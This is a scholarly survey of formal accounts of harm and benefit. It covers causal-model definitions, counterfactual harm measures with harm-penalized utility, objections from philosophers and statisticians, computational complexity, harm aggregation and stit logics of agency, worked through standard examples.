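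In the expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues define benefit symmetrically to harm, except that the default for benefit may be higher. Ann's watering then benefits Cora if a living plant is better for Cora than her default. If Ann had no obligation to water the plant, the default could be a dead plant, with utility 0, and the watering was a benefit. If she had promised to water it, Cora could expect to find it alive, so one might set the default at 1, and the watering would only have given Cora what she was due. The same analysis applies if Ann instead suggests that Ben water the plant. Her suggestion is a but-for cause of the plant's survival, so it also meets the causal condition, and she no longer gets more credit for asking than for watering the plant herself.

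### A heart attack and a cannonball

In an example of Bradley's, Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had still been alive. The heart attack seems harmful, but Batman would have died a millisecond later without it.

Let H = 1 if he has a heart attack, C = 1 if the cannonball hits him, and D = 1 if he dies. A model with only these variables would have the equation D = H or C, like that of the two snipers, and could not show which event killed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore add S, for his dying of the heart attack, and K, for the cannonball's killing him:

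- S = H
- K = C and not S
- D = S or K

The second equation represents the fact that a cannonball cannot kill someone who is already dead.

| Case | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, and K stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cannonball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The heart attack fails the but-for test, because Batman also dies in the second row. But K was actually 0, so AC2 allows us to hold it at 0, and he lives in the third row, where we do so. The heart attack therefore caused him to be dead rather than alive. If we give life a utility of 1, death a utility of 0, and set the default at 1, then H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because he would have been no worse off without the heart attack, so the heart attack strictly harmed him.

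The cannonball did not cause Batman's death. Without it S is still 1, so he dies whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The equations are those of the bottle example, with the heart attack in place of Suzy's throw and the cannonball in place of Billy's. The example also shows that X need not be anyone's choice. Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral because they want their definition to cover natural events such as forest fires.

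The verdict depends on the extra variables. As Halpern points out, the modified definition can identify a cause in a case like this only if the actual value of some variable in the model reveals the causal connection. Here that variable is K. The modeler must already know that the cannonball did not kill Batman and include that fact in the model.

### The car that hits the fence

The third condition matters in an example in which a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert the driver, Bob, but the system allows a driver 10 seconds to react, and the cars will collide in 8. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is hurt. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely.

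The manufacturer has given the car two options, to carry on (F = 0) or to steer into the fence (F = 1). Let C = 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, FH = 1 if Bob's car hits the fence, and CH = 1 if it hits the other car. The model is:

- F = C
- FH = F
- CH = C and not FH
- O = 1 if the car hits neither, 0.5 if it hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the stationary car

Bob's utility equals O, and the default is that he is unhurt, with utility 1. In the actual case, C = F = FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5, so H1 holds. If we set F to 0 and hold nothing fixed, CH becomes 1 and O falls to 0. But if we also hold CH at its actual value of 0, O rises to 1. So steering into the fence rather than carrying on caused Bob to have a mild injury rather than none, which means H2 holds and the car harmed him. H3 fails because his actual utility of 0.5 is higher than the 0 he would have had if the car had carried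 on. The manufacturer can therefore concede that the car harmed Bob but argue that the harm was justified, since carrying on would have strictly harmed him.

Bob disagrees because he believes that with a warning he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without getting hurt. In his model F has a third value, F = 2, for alerting the driver. If he is right about his driving, that option leads to O = 1 with nothing held fixed, so all three conditions hold and the car strictly harmed him. The two sides agree about what happened and about the default, but disagree about which options F should include. Beckers and colleagues want the definition only to identify that disagreement, not to settle it.

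It is debatable whether the car harmed Bob in the manufacturer's model, because the verdict depends on a contingency in which the car neither turns nor hits the obstacle in front of it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that there is contrastive causation in a case with essentially the same structure, and conclude that there is no harm. Beckers and colleagues reply that these critics never define causation, so nobody can reconstruct how they reached that conclusion.

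Carlson's punch has the same structure, with the fist as the fence and the baseball bat as the stationary car. If we hold fixed the fact that no bat hit him, he is unhurt without the punch, so the punch harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because the bat would have been worse. Most people will welcome the verdict that the punch harmed him, but anyone who accepts it and still denies that the car harmed Bob needs to find a difference between the cases that is not in the equations. Anyone who counts only strict harm as harm has to accept that the punch did none. The counterfactual account classed the punch as a benefit, but this account does not, because the punch left Carlson below the default of being unhurt.

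In the car example, H3 identifies a case where the better outcome was never available, but it does not always do so. Beckers and colleagues describe a person who must choose which of two children will live. Both outcomes are equally bad for her, and the default is that both children live. Suppose she chooses the first child. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch her choice to the second, both live, so H2 holds. H3 also holds, because the outcome would actually have been no worse for her if she had chosen the second child. Her choice therefore strictly harmed her, as the other choice would have.

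Beckers and colleagues present this as a difference between their definition and the counterfactual account. It is hard to reconcile with their argument about surgery, though, because the person choosing also got the best outcome available to her. The result also depends on having a separate variable for each child's survival. With the single outcome variable that they recommend, nothing is left to hold fixed and the choice does not harm her. Richens and colleagues make a related objection to the quantitative version of the definition, which requires considering every possible action and contingency.

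### How hard it is to decide whether there was harm

To show that an event was a cause, we have to find a suitable set W, and the number of candidate sets doubles with each variable that we could hold fixed. The plant example has only two candidates, the empty set and the set containing B. With twenty such variables, there are about a million.

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event X = x is an actual cause is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding them may be slow, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. His proof turns any logical formula φ into a causal model. The variables X1 to Xn in φ all copy the value of another variable, X0, and Y is 1 exactly when X0 is 1 and φ is true. In the actual context X0 is 0, so all the others are 0 too. If we set X0 to 1, each of X1 to Xn also becomes 1 unless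 we include it in W, which holds it at 0. Choosing W therefore amounts to choosing which variables in φ are true. So X0 = 0 is a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some assignment makes φ true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is the classic NP-complete problem.

When X may contain several variables, AC3 requires that no smaller part of X would suffice. Checking this means ruling out every W for every smaller part. Problems that require showing that one search succeeds and another fails belong to a class called DP, and Halpern showed that deciding causation in general is DP-complete. Beckers and colleagues proved the same for both harm and strict harm. Part of their proof shows that harm is at least as hard to decide as causation. For any question of whether X = x causes φ, they add an outcome variable with utility 0 if φ is true and 1 if it is false, and set the default at 1. H1 is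 then satisfied automatically, and X = x harms the person exactly when it causes φ.

They also considered how hard it is to compute the amount of harm. A computer can list the possible amounts and halve the list with each yes-or-no question about whether the harm is at least a given amount. Ten questions are enough for about a thousand amounts, although each question may be hard to answer.

Beckers and colleagues do not expect this to be a major obstacle in practice. They think many of the cases people want to judge involve few variables with few values, so a computer can check all the possibilities. The manufacturer's model of the car has just five variables besides the background ones. When there are many variables, policymakers may prefer a simplified model anyway because it is easier to think about, and symmetries in a large problem may make it easier than the worst case. If the but-for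 test is good enough, there is no need to search for W. These expectations are reasonable, but they are not results about any particular large model.

### Objections to causal accounts

Johansson and Risberg agree that causal accounts avoid some problems of the counterfactual account, but they think every version has its own counterexamples, several of which they developed with Carlson. The formal definition handles some of these counterexamples through its causal part alone, and others only through the default.

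On one version of the causal account, an event harms someone if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. In a case against this version, Bamm-Bamm is getting over a long illness and would recover fully, but his mother does not want him to get well and gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up as well off as he was before the drug, so on this version she did not harm him. H2 compares his condition with the recovery he would otherwise have made, so she did harm him, provided that the default is good health and not the condition he was already in. The formal definition also counts a painless killing as a harm, because it compares being dead with staying alive, whether or not death is bad in itself.

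Other objections depend on how philosophers choose the state to compare with the actual one. In one example, Barney has a painful disease and can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. He takes only A, because he believes that A alone will cure him completely and that both together will cure him only partly. In fact, A alone cures him partly, both pills would have cured him completely, and without A nothing would have helped. Taking pill A did not harm him, but it caused his partial cure. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg take the closest possibility in which he does not have a partial cure to be one where he takes both pills and is better off. A causal account that compares these two states therefore implies that taking pill A harmed him.

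In the model that Beckers and colleagues use, O is 2 when Barney takes both pills, 1 when he takes only A, and 0 when he does not take A. Barney would have considered B only if he had not taken A, so B = not A. The actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and O = 1. If we set A to 0, then O = 0 whether B becomes 1 or we hold it at 0. Neither case gives a better outcome than the actual one, so under H2 taking pill A did not harm him, even if the default is a complete cure. Under H2, we start from an alternative action and work out what follows from it, rather than starting from an alternative state of health and working out how Barney might have reached it. If we set B to 1 and leave A at 1, then O = 2, so not taking pill B on Tuesday did harm him if the default is a complete cure.

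A second tear gas case has the same solution. The Joker sprays one of Batman's eyes and has no gas left for the other. The Riddler has his own can and is tempted to join in but decides against it. If Batman had not had gas in exactly one eye, that would have been because the Riddler had sprayed the other eye too, so comparing states makes the Joker's attack look harmless. But if the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler would have left Batman alone. If O is the number of eyes with gas in them, the Joker's spraying rather than not spraying caused O = 1 rather than O = 0, so the attack was harmful.

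Johansson and Risberg raise another objection to contrastive accounts like Bontly's, using the case in which Batman gives Robin the lesser of two good sets of golf clubs. Suppose the better set has two clubs and the lesser set has one. Giving Robin the lesser set rather than nothing caused him to own an odd rather than an even number of clubs. If he had owned an even number, he would have had the two better clubs, so the account seems to imply that the present harmed him. In the formal definition, however, the outcome variable records which clubs Robin has, and o′ must be the result of the alternative x′. If x′ is giving him nothing, then o′ is having no clubs, which is worse for him.

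However, x′ could also be giving Robin the better set. That would have led to a better outcome, so H2 holds, and only H1 prevents the gift from counting as a harm. Robin was not entitled to any clubs, so the gift leaves him above the default. Bontly's account has no default, so it cannot conclude that the gift is harmless.

The verdict also depends on the default when a hundred fans queue to cure Batman, each acting only if nobody ahead of her has done so. The first fan gives him her pill, although the last has a slightly better one that tastes of strawberries. If the first fan had kept her pill and fans 2 to 99 had still done nothing, the last fan would have given Batman the strawberry pill, so H2 holds. H3 also holds, because if the first fan had really kept her pill, the second would have stepped in and Batman would have been just as well off. If the default is that Batman is cured, H1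 fails and the first fan did not harm him. But if the last pill would cure him completely and the others only partly, and the default is full health, then H1 holds too. By the definition, the first fan then strictly harmed Batman, even though she gave him the only pill she had.

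## Measuring the size of an effect against a default

The conditions for actual causation determine whether an action harmed or benefited someone. A doctor choosing between two drugs also needs to know how much harm and benefit to expect from each. Two rival measures, both proposed in 2022, subtract one utility from another. Richens and colleagues compare the outcome with the result of a default action, while Beckers and colleagues compare it with a default utility.

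### A default action

Suppose the agent did a, the outcome was y, and the default action is ā. The default might have led to any of several outcomes y\*. Let P(y\* | a, y) be the probability that it would have led to y\*, given what actually happened. Richens and colleagues define harm h and benefit b as follows, with each sum running over all the outcomes y\*:

- h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y))
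- b(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(a, y) − U(ā, y\*))

Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a chance that the person would have been better off from cancelling a chance that she would have been worse off. When the context is known, only one y\* is possible, so the formulas reduce to the difference between two utilities. The expected harm of an action, calculated before taking it, is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

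In the plant example, let the default be that Ann does nothing, and suppose that Ben is at home with probability 0.9. If he is at home, Ann's watering has a benefit of 0, because he would have watered the plant himself. If he is away, the benefit is 1. The expected benefit is therefore 0.1 and the expected harm is 0. Cora's expected utility also rises by 0.1, from 0.9 to 1. This is an instance of a general theorem:

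E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

The proof uses the fact that max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for any number z. If z is the difference in utility between the action and the default in a given context, averaging over contexts gives the theorem.

Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question and offer no general method for choosing it. They think the way people ask about harm usually implies a default. If guidelines require a treatment and a doctor gives none, the natural comparison is with the required treatment. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the comparison is with doing nothing, so she harms nobody. On this approach, Batman does no harm by keeping the golf clubs, because he had no obligation to give Robin anything and the default is therefore keeping them. But a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for does harm equal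 to the clubs' full value.

### Penalizing harm

The theorem implies that an expected utility maximizer does not care about harm as such. If one action has 10 units more expected harm than another and 10 units more expected benefit, she is indifferent between them. To represent people who do care, Richens and colleagues define a harm-penalized utility, V = U − λh, where λ measures aversion to harm. A person with positive λ needs 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for one unit of harm.

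Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because the penalty covers market swings that would have happened anyway. An assistant that subtracts λ times the expected harm multiplies by 20 when λ is below about 12. Otherwise it makes the trade, which always leaves Alice $10 better off than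 the default.

### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Maximizing harm-penalized utility with a positive λ never selects such an action, because the other one would score higher. They prove that this guarantee fails for any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome, such as expected utility or the reward and cost functions of standard machine learning. For any such objective, the environment could change so that maximizing the objective selects a strictly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained after the change. The main condition is that the best outcome of each action is better than the worst outcome of the others. The general theorem requires two actions besides the default, but one is enough for expected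 utility.

For example, suppose half of all patients recover from a disease without treatment, and each of two drugs also has a recovery rate of one half. In one possible world, the patients who recover on the first drug are exactly those who would have recovered anyway, so it harms nobody, while the second drug saves all the other patients and kills everyone who would have recovered without it. In another possible world, the two drugs' effects are swapped. The recovery rates are the same in both worlds, so an objective based on outcomes alone will favor the same drug in both, and in one of them that drug is the harmful one.

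The theorem applies to choices between actions other than the default. An objective that always rewarded the default would never select a strictly harmful action, because the default does no harm compared with itself. The theorem shows only that a damaging change is possible, not that it is likely. A harm-averse agent avoids the mistake only if it knows which of the two worlds it is in, and it cannot learn this from recovery rates alone.

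### The dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to the results of randomized trials, that predicts how much symptoms improve at each daily dose. They set the default at a dose of zero. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day, but the variation between patients grows with the dose, and so does the chance that a patient ends up worse than without the drug. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Average improvement changes little near its peak, so a lower dose can halve the expected harm with 0.2% less improvement, or reduce it by 90% with 2% less.

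However, these are percentages of a very small harm. With the paper's parameters, about 4 patients in 1,000 would be worse off at 19.3 mg than at zero. The expected harm is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, while the expected improvement is about 10.4 points. This is why lowering the dose by 2 mg takes a λ as large as 100. The model's utility is the improvement in symptoms, so the harm does not include side effects. The study shows that the method works on a realistic model, but it is weak evidence that doctors are prescribing too much.

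### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues keep the causal condition H2 and add a measure of size. If doing x rather than x′ caused the outcome o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is:

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here d is the default utility. The total harm is the largest value of this expression over all x′ and o′ that meet the causal condition. The default limits the harm because only a shortfall below the default counts, and the utility of o′ limits it because the alternative would have given the person no more than that.

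They illustrate the formula with a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, and a 20% tip is customary, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash, the restaurant accepts only cash tips, and there is no cash machine nearby. If she leaves all $5, she does not harm the waiter, although he gets much less than the default. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30 instead, the waiter would be happiest with all of it, but any tip of $20 or more would do him no harm.

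Minimizing harm can therefore conflict with maximizing utility, as it also does in the earlier example of a doctor choosing between a drug with utility 0.5 and an operation that either cures the patient or, with probability p, kills him. If the patient has lived with the drug for years, 0.5 may be a reasonable default. The drug then does no harm, while the operation has an expected harm of 0.5p. Minimizing harm favors the drug however small p is. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it reflects the idea that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But if p were one in a million, few patients would want their doctor to ignore the cure, so a sensible rule has to count benefits too.

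To do this, they replace the single default with an interval from d₁ to d₂. Utilities below d₁ can be harms, utilities above d₂ can be benefits, and those in between are neither. For example, guests at a child's birthday party might be expected to bring a present worth $15 to $20. A guest who brings nothing harms the child, and one who spends $50 benefits her. Reversing the formula for harm, with d₂ as the default, gives the benefit relative to x′ and o′:

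max(0, u(o) − max(d₂, u(o′)))

Again, the total is the largest value over all suitable x′ and o′. When Ann waters the plant, u(o) is 1 and u(o′), the utility of a dead plant, is 0. The benefit is then 1 − d₂, which is 1 if Cora had no reason to expect a living plant and 0 if Ann had promised her one. If Ann had only said that she would try, d₂ might be 0.4 and the benefit 0.6. Asking Ben to water the plant has the same benefit.

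The interval also prevents options between the best and the worst from counting as both a harm and a benefit, as they did before, because no utility can be both below d₁ and above d₂.

But expected benefit minus expected harm no longer has to equal the change in expected utility. With d₂ = 0, Ann's watering has a benefit of 1 whether or not Ben is at home, so its expected benefit is 1, although it raises Cora's expected utility by only 0.1. The increase of 0.1 is more useful for deciding whether Ann should make a special trip to water the plant, and the expected benefit of 1 is more useful for deciding whether Cora should thank her.

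The default may also vary with the setting. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between the same gambles in high-stakes and low-stakes settings. Rigoli and colleagues thought the setting had changed people's utilities, but a change in the default would explain the results equally well.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Both groups apply their measures to an example that Richens and colleagues devised. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. In total, 80% of patients recover with either treatment, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

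In their model, patients vary in three independent ways. Half are robust, meaning they recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Utility is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must be resistant and not robust, so he would have died anyway, and the treatment harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic. Half of those are robust and would have lived, so it harms 10% of patients. The expected benefits are 0.3 for treatment 1 (0.5 × 0.6) and 0.4 for treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.8). Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, the difference between recovery rates of 80% and 50%, so treatment 1 is preferred for any positive λ.

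Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured, since effective treatments exist, and compare each option with all the others. When treatment 2 kills a patient, it preempts the disease, so it causes his death even if the disease would have killed him. It therefore harms all of the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% of patients to die. Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, and for those patients, giving treatment 1 instead was a but-for cause of death. Treatment 1 therefore harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. The remaining 4% would have died under any option, and Beckers and colleagues find nothing to hold fixed that would change this. By the same reasoning, giving no treatment harms 46%, which is the 50% who die without treatment minus the 4% whom neither treatment could save.

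| | Recover | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, if the default is being cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

The 16% figure holds only if treatment 2 fails to cure the disease in allergic patients, which the example does not specify. Suppose instead that treatment 2 cures the disease in everyone and that the allergic reaction is a separate event. A patient who dies after treatment 1 has had no allergic reaction. If we hold that fact fixed and switch him to treatment 2, he lives, even if he is allergic. Treatment 1 then harms the last 4% as well, and the two treatments are equally harmful.

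### What each side objects to

Beckers and colleagues reject the but-for test, the comparison with a single alternative, and the choice of no treatment as the default. They object most strongly to the default, because it implies that a hospital that turned every patient away would harm nobody. They add that it would make no treatment preferable to treatment 2. This is true if the hospital only minimizes harm, but harm-penalized utility also includes the lives saved. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. However, Richens and colleagues used λ values of 10 and 100 in their dose study, and at those values a hospital that had only treatment 2 would turn patients away.

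In another objection, a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a fatal reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the drug did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and that any action is harmless compared with itself. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient probably wants to compare it with giving no drug, and by that comparison the drug was harmful. This reply gives the right answer here only because the person asking already knows which comparison produces it.

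In an appendix, Richens and colleagues argue that the default-utility definition implies harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fixed and suppose that the officer attempted the rescue, the soldier lives, so the officer harmed him under the definition.

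This case has the same structure as Ann's watering, with the first sharpshooter in Ben's place. Anyone who credits Ann but denies that the officer did harm needs a reason from outside the equations, as in the case of the bodyguard's antidote.

Their next case is about the default itself. Alice could give Bob her golf clubs but has no obligation to. Eve plans to rob him, and would not dare if he were holding a club. Alice keeps the clubs and Eve robs Bob. Suppose Bob's utility is 0 if he is robbed, 0.5 if he is left alone without clubs, and 1 if he has the clubs. The robbery counts as a harm only if the default is above 0. If the default is 0.5, Eve harmed Bob by 0.5, but so did Alice, because giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. This happens because the default is set for Bob, so it is the same for everyone who affects him. With default actions, one can expect Eve not to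 rob people without expecting Alice to give her clubs away.

In another case, Alice steals $100 from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $100, so he ends up with the $1 he started with. If the default is $1, he is not below it, so the theft did not harm him. The default would have to be $101 to give a harm of $100, and higher still for a bigger theft. The objection is fair, but the basic formula that Richens and colleagues use also gives a harm of zero, because without the theft Eve would have given Bob nothing and he would still have had $1. They get a harm of $100 only with a path-specific version of their measure, which leaves out the theft's effect on Eve.

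They also object to comparing each patient's treatment with the best one for that patient. Drug trials normally compare a drug with a placebo, and if a drug helps some patients less than a rival would, doctors call it less effective for those patients, not harmful. The two figures for treatment 1 differ because the 0% describes the drug itself, while the 16% describes the doctor's choice of it over treatment 2. A patient who dies after treatment 1 but would have survived with treatment 2 can complain about that choice, but not about the drug.

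### Whether harm aversion is coherent

Harm-penalized utility depends on outcomes that never happened, and some statisticians doubt that such preferences make sense. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a game of Russian roulette in which a player must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. Suppose the more dangerous gun is the default and the results with the two guns are independent. Switching to the safer gun saves the player's life with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, and kills him when he would otherwise have lived with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The benefit exceeds the harm by 1/42. But if λ is more than 0.2, the penalty for harm is more than 1/42, and the player keeps the more dangerous gun. In Gelman and Mikhaeil's original version, a life saved by switching counts half as much as a life lost, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

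*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) replies that, with the same numbers, choosing the option with the lower success rate can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose a judge can release a defendant or demand cash bail. With bail, 6/7 of defendants avoid being arrested again before trial, and 5/6 do with release. If a defendant's outcome with bail is independent of their outcome with release, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm done by the state may prefer release.

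They also prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for representing preferences by an expected utility. Their proof ranks complete descriptions that include what would have happened under every option. Ranking options by their actual outcomes alone can violate the axioms. The proof answers the objection that these preferences are incoherent, but coherent preferences can still be foolish, such as a preference for keeping the more dangerous gun.

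One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe three ways of treating latent tuberculosis that break this rule. They number the outcomes from 1, death, to 6, a cure without side effects:

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
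| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a change would help at least as many patients as it harms will therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. This leaves at least two thirds of patients worse off than they would be with no treatment.

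The circle arises because the doctor counts how many patients are better or worse off, ignores by how much, and changes the baseline at each step. With a fixed default, harm-penalized utility gives each treatment a single number, so the treatments can be ranked without a circle. If the default is instead whatever the patient is taking now, a harm-averse doctor would stay with whichever treatment came first. All three treatments have an average outcome of 3.5, so any change brings some harm and no gain in expected utility.

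### Adding up harm

The simplest way to combine harms is to average each person's harm over the possible outcomes and then add up the averages. Beckers and colleagues think this often doesn't match people's judgments, and they consider two changes.

The first is to weight probabilities. In their example, the chance of a fatal accident on a car trip is one in a million at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow, safe one 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000. Driving slowly has an expected utility of about 0.4 and driving at the limit about 0, but most people drive at the limit even when they know the risks. One can represent this by replacing each probability with a weight and treating very small probabilities as 0. People sometimes give small probabilities too much weight instead. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans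 drove instead of flying, presumably because they overweighted the risk of another attack, and more people died as a result.

Beckers and colleagues use these weights to resolve a puzzle from Norcross. Most people think that one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches. The headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people readily drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller. But if a poisonous gas exposed five million people to the same risk, that would seem worse than one death. The three judgments form a circle. Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the familiar risk from driving as zero and exaggerate the frightening risk from gas, so the two risks have different weighted harms and there is no circle.

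This plausibly explains why people judge as they do, but it gives less reason to think they are right, because each risk can be expected to kill five people. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the low weight on driving might reflect a real preference, since people value being able to drive when they like and get nothing from living near poisonous gas. If so, one could count that freedom as a benefit and leave the probabilities unchanged.

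Their second change is a penalty for concentrating harm on a few people. Suppose a policy takes one unit of utility from each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total harm is 1,000 whether a lottery picks the victims or they all belong to one poor minority, but most people would object much more to the second policy. Weighting does not explain this, because exaggerating small probabilities would make the lottery look worse than harming the same number of people for certain. Beckers and colleagues therefore list in advance groups that a policy must not single out, and add a fixed penalty α if the average harm in any of them exceeds the average in the whole population by more than β. Under the lottery, everyone has an expected harm of 0.01, so there is no penalty. If the victims are a listed group of 1,000, their average harm is 1, and the penalty applies for any β below 0.99.

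A listed group can be a single person, which is relevant to a standard objection to adding up utilities. Five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. Beckers and colleagues say that killing Billy harms him, while sparing him harms nobody if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health. By their own formula, however, sparing him harms nobody only if the patients' default is as low as dying. If the default is staying alive, even in poor health, then refusing the transplants harms all five, though a large enough α would still protect Billy.

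It would also make one death worse than five million headaches, if the person who dies counts as a group. But according to Norcross, most people would judge one death worse than any number of headaches. For any fixed α, enough headaches will add up to more than the death and the penalty together.

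## Definitions in logics of agency and action

The definitions so far need an equation for everything in the story, including what Ben would do if Ann left the plant dry. Logics of agency start with the courses events could take from the moment of choice, and define what an agent brings about by comparing the courses that fit her choice with those that don't. They don't need to specify which of the other courses would have followed if she had chosen differently.

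### Seeing to it that something happens

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff set out the best-known of these logics, stit (short for "sees to it that"), in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) describes how stit represents time as a tree. Each moment has one past but may have many possible futures, and a history is a complete path through the tree. By acting, an agent rules out some histories, but she usually cannot pick a single one, because much depends on chance and on other people. Her options at a moment therefore divide the histories through it into groups called choice cells, one for each option.

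Let H be the set of all histories through the moment, h the actual one, and C(h) the agent's choice cell that contains h. For any statement φ, let |φ| be the set of histories in H on which φ is true. The usual operator, which John Horty and Belnap present in *The deliberative stit* (1995), has two conditions. On h, the agent sees to it that φ if:

- D1: C(h) ⊆ |φ|, so her choice guarantees φ.
- D2: |φ| ≠ H, so φ was not settled anyway.

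A simpler operator, the Chellas stit, has only the first condition. It implies that whatever Ann does, she sees to it that the sun rises. D2 excludes such results. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) puts a similar restriction on obligations. The weak version of this restriction requires that a violation be possible, and the strong version requires that the agent's own behavior be able to produce one.

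The tree is unnecessary when all the choices happen at one moment. As *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) explains, a set of possible worlds divided into choice cells is then enough. Suppose Ann and Ben decide at the same time, and neither decision depends on the other. There are four histories:

| History | Ann waters | Ben waters | The plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | lives |
| 2 | yes | no | lives |
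| 3 | no | yes | lives |
| 4 | no | no | dies |

Ann's choice cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If history 2 is actual, the plant lives throughout Ann's cell {1, 2} and dies on history 4, so both conditions hold and Ann sees to it that the plant lives. On history 1, Ann and Ben each see to it that the plant lives. Under the but-for test, neither watering is a cause in that case, and under Halpern's definition each is only part of the cause. On history 4 the plant dies, but neither Ann nor Ben sees to it that it dies, because Ann's cell also contains history 3, where Ben saves the plant, and Ben's also contains history 2, where Ann saves it.

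In the original story Ben waits to see what Ann does, so the two choices come one after the other. If Ben might have stayed in bed, then on some history neither of them waters the plant, and Ann sees to it that the plant lives. But if Ben was certain to step in, the plant lives on every history, so D2 fails and Ann does not see to it. The result therefore depends on whether Ben could have failed to step in, regardless of whether he would have.

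Standard stit logics assume that agents who choose at the same moment are independent, meaning that every combination of their options is possible. Sergot (2021) lists two reasons given for this. Ming Xu held that an option is a real alternative only if carrying it out is entirely up to the agent. Belnap and Perloff held that one agent's options can depend on another's choice only if that choice lies in the past. Sergot calls the assumption a technical requirement that is easy to avoid, and gives a model without it, in which two agents have three possible courses of events between them. Ann and Ben would fit that model if they had only one watering can, because either or neither could water the plant, but not both. Whether agents are independent may, however, depend on how finely the modeler describes their options. If Ann and Ben can each reach for the can, and Ann gets it when both do,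 then all four combinations of reaching and not reaching are possible, and the two are independent again.

Independence implies that, at a single moment, no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. Suppose Ann's choice guaranteed that Ben saw to it that the plant lived. Each of Ben's options is compatible with her choice, so each would have to guarantee the plant's survival. The plant would then live on every history, which contradicts D2 for Ben. A logic of one person's influence on another's choice therefore needs more than this operator.

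### Adding good and bad results

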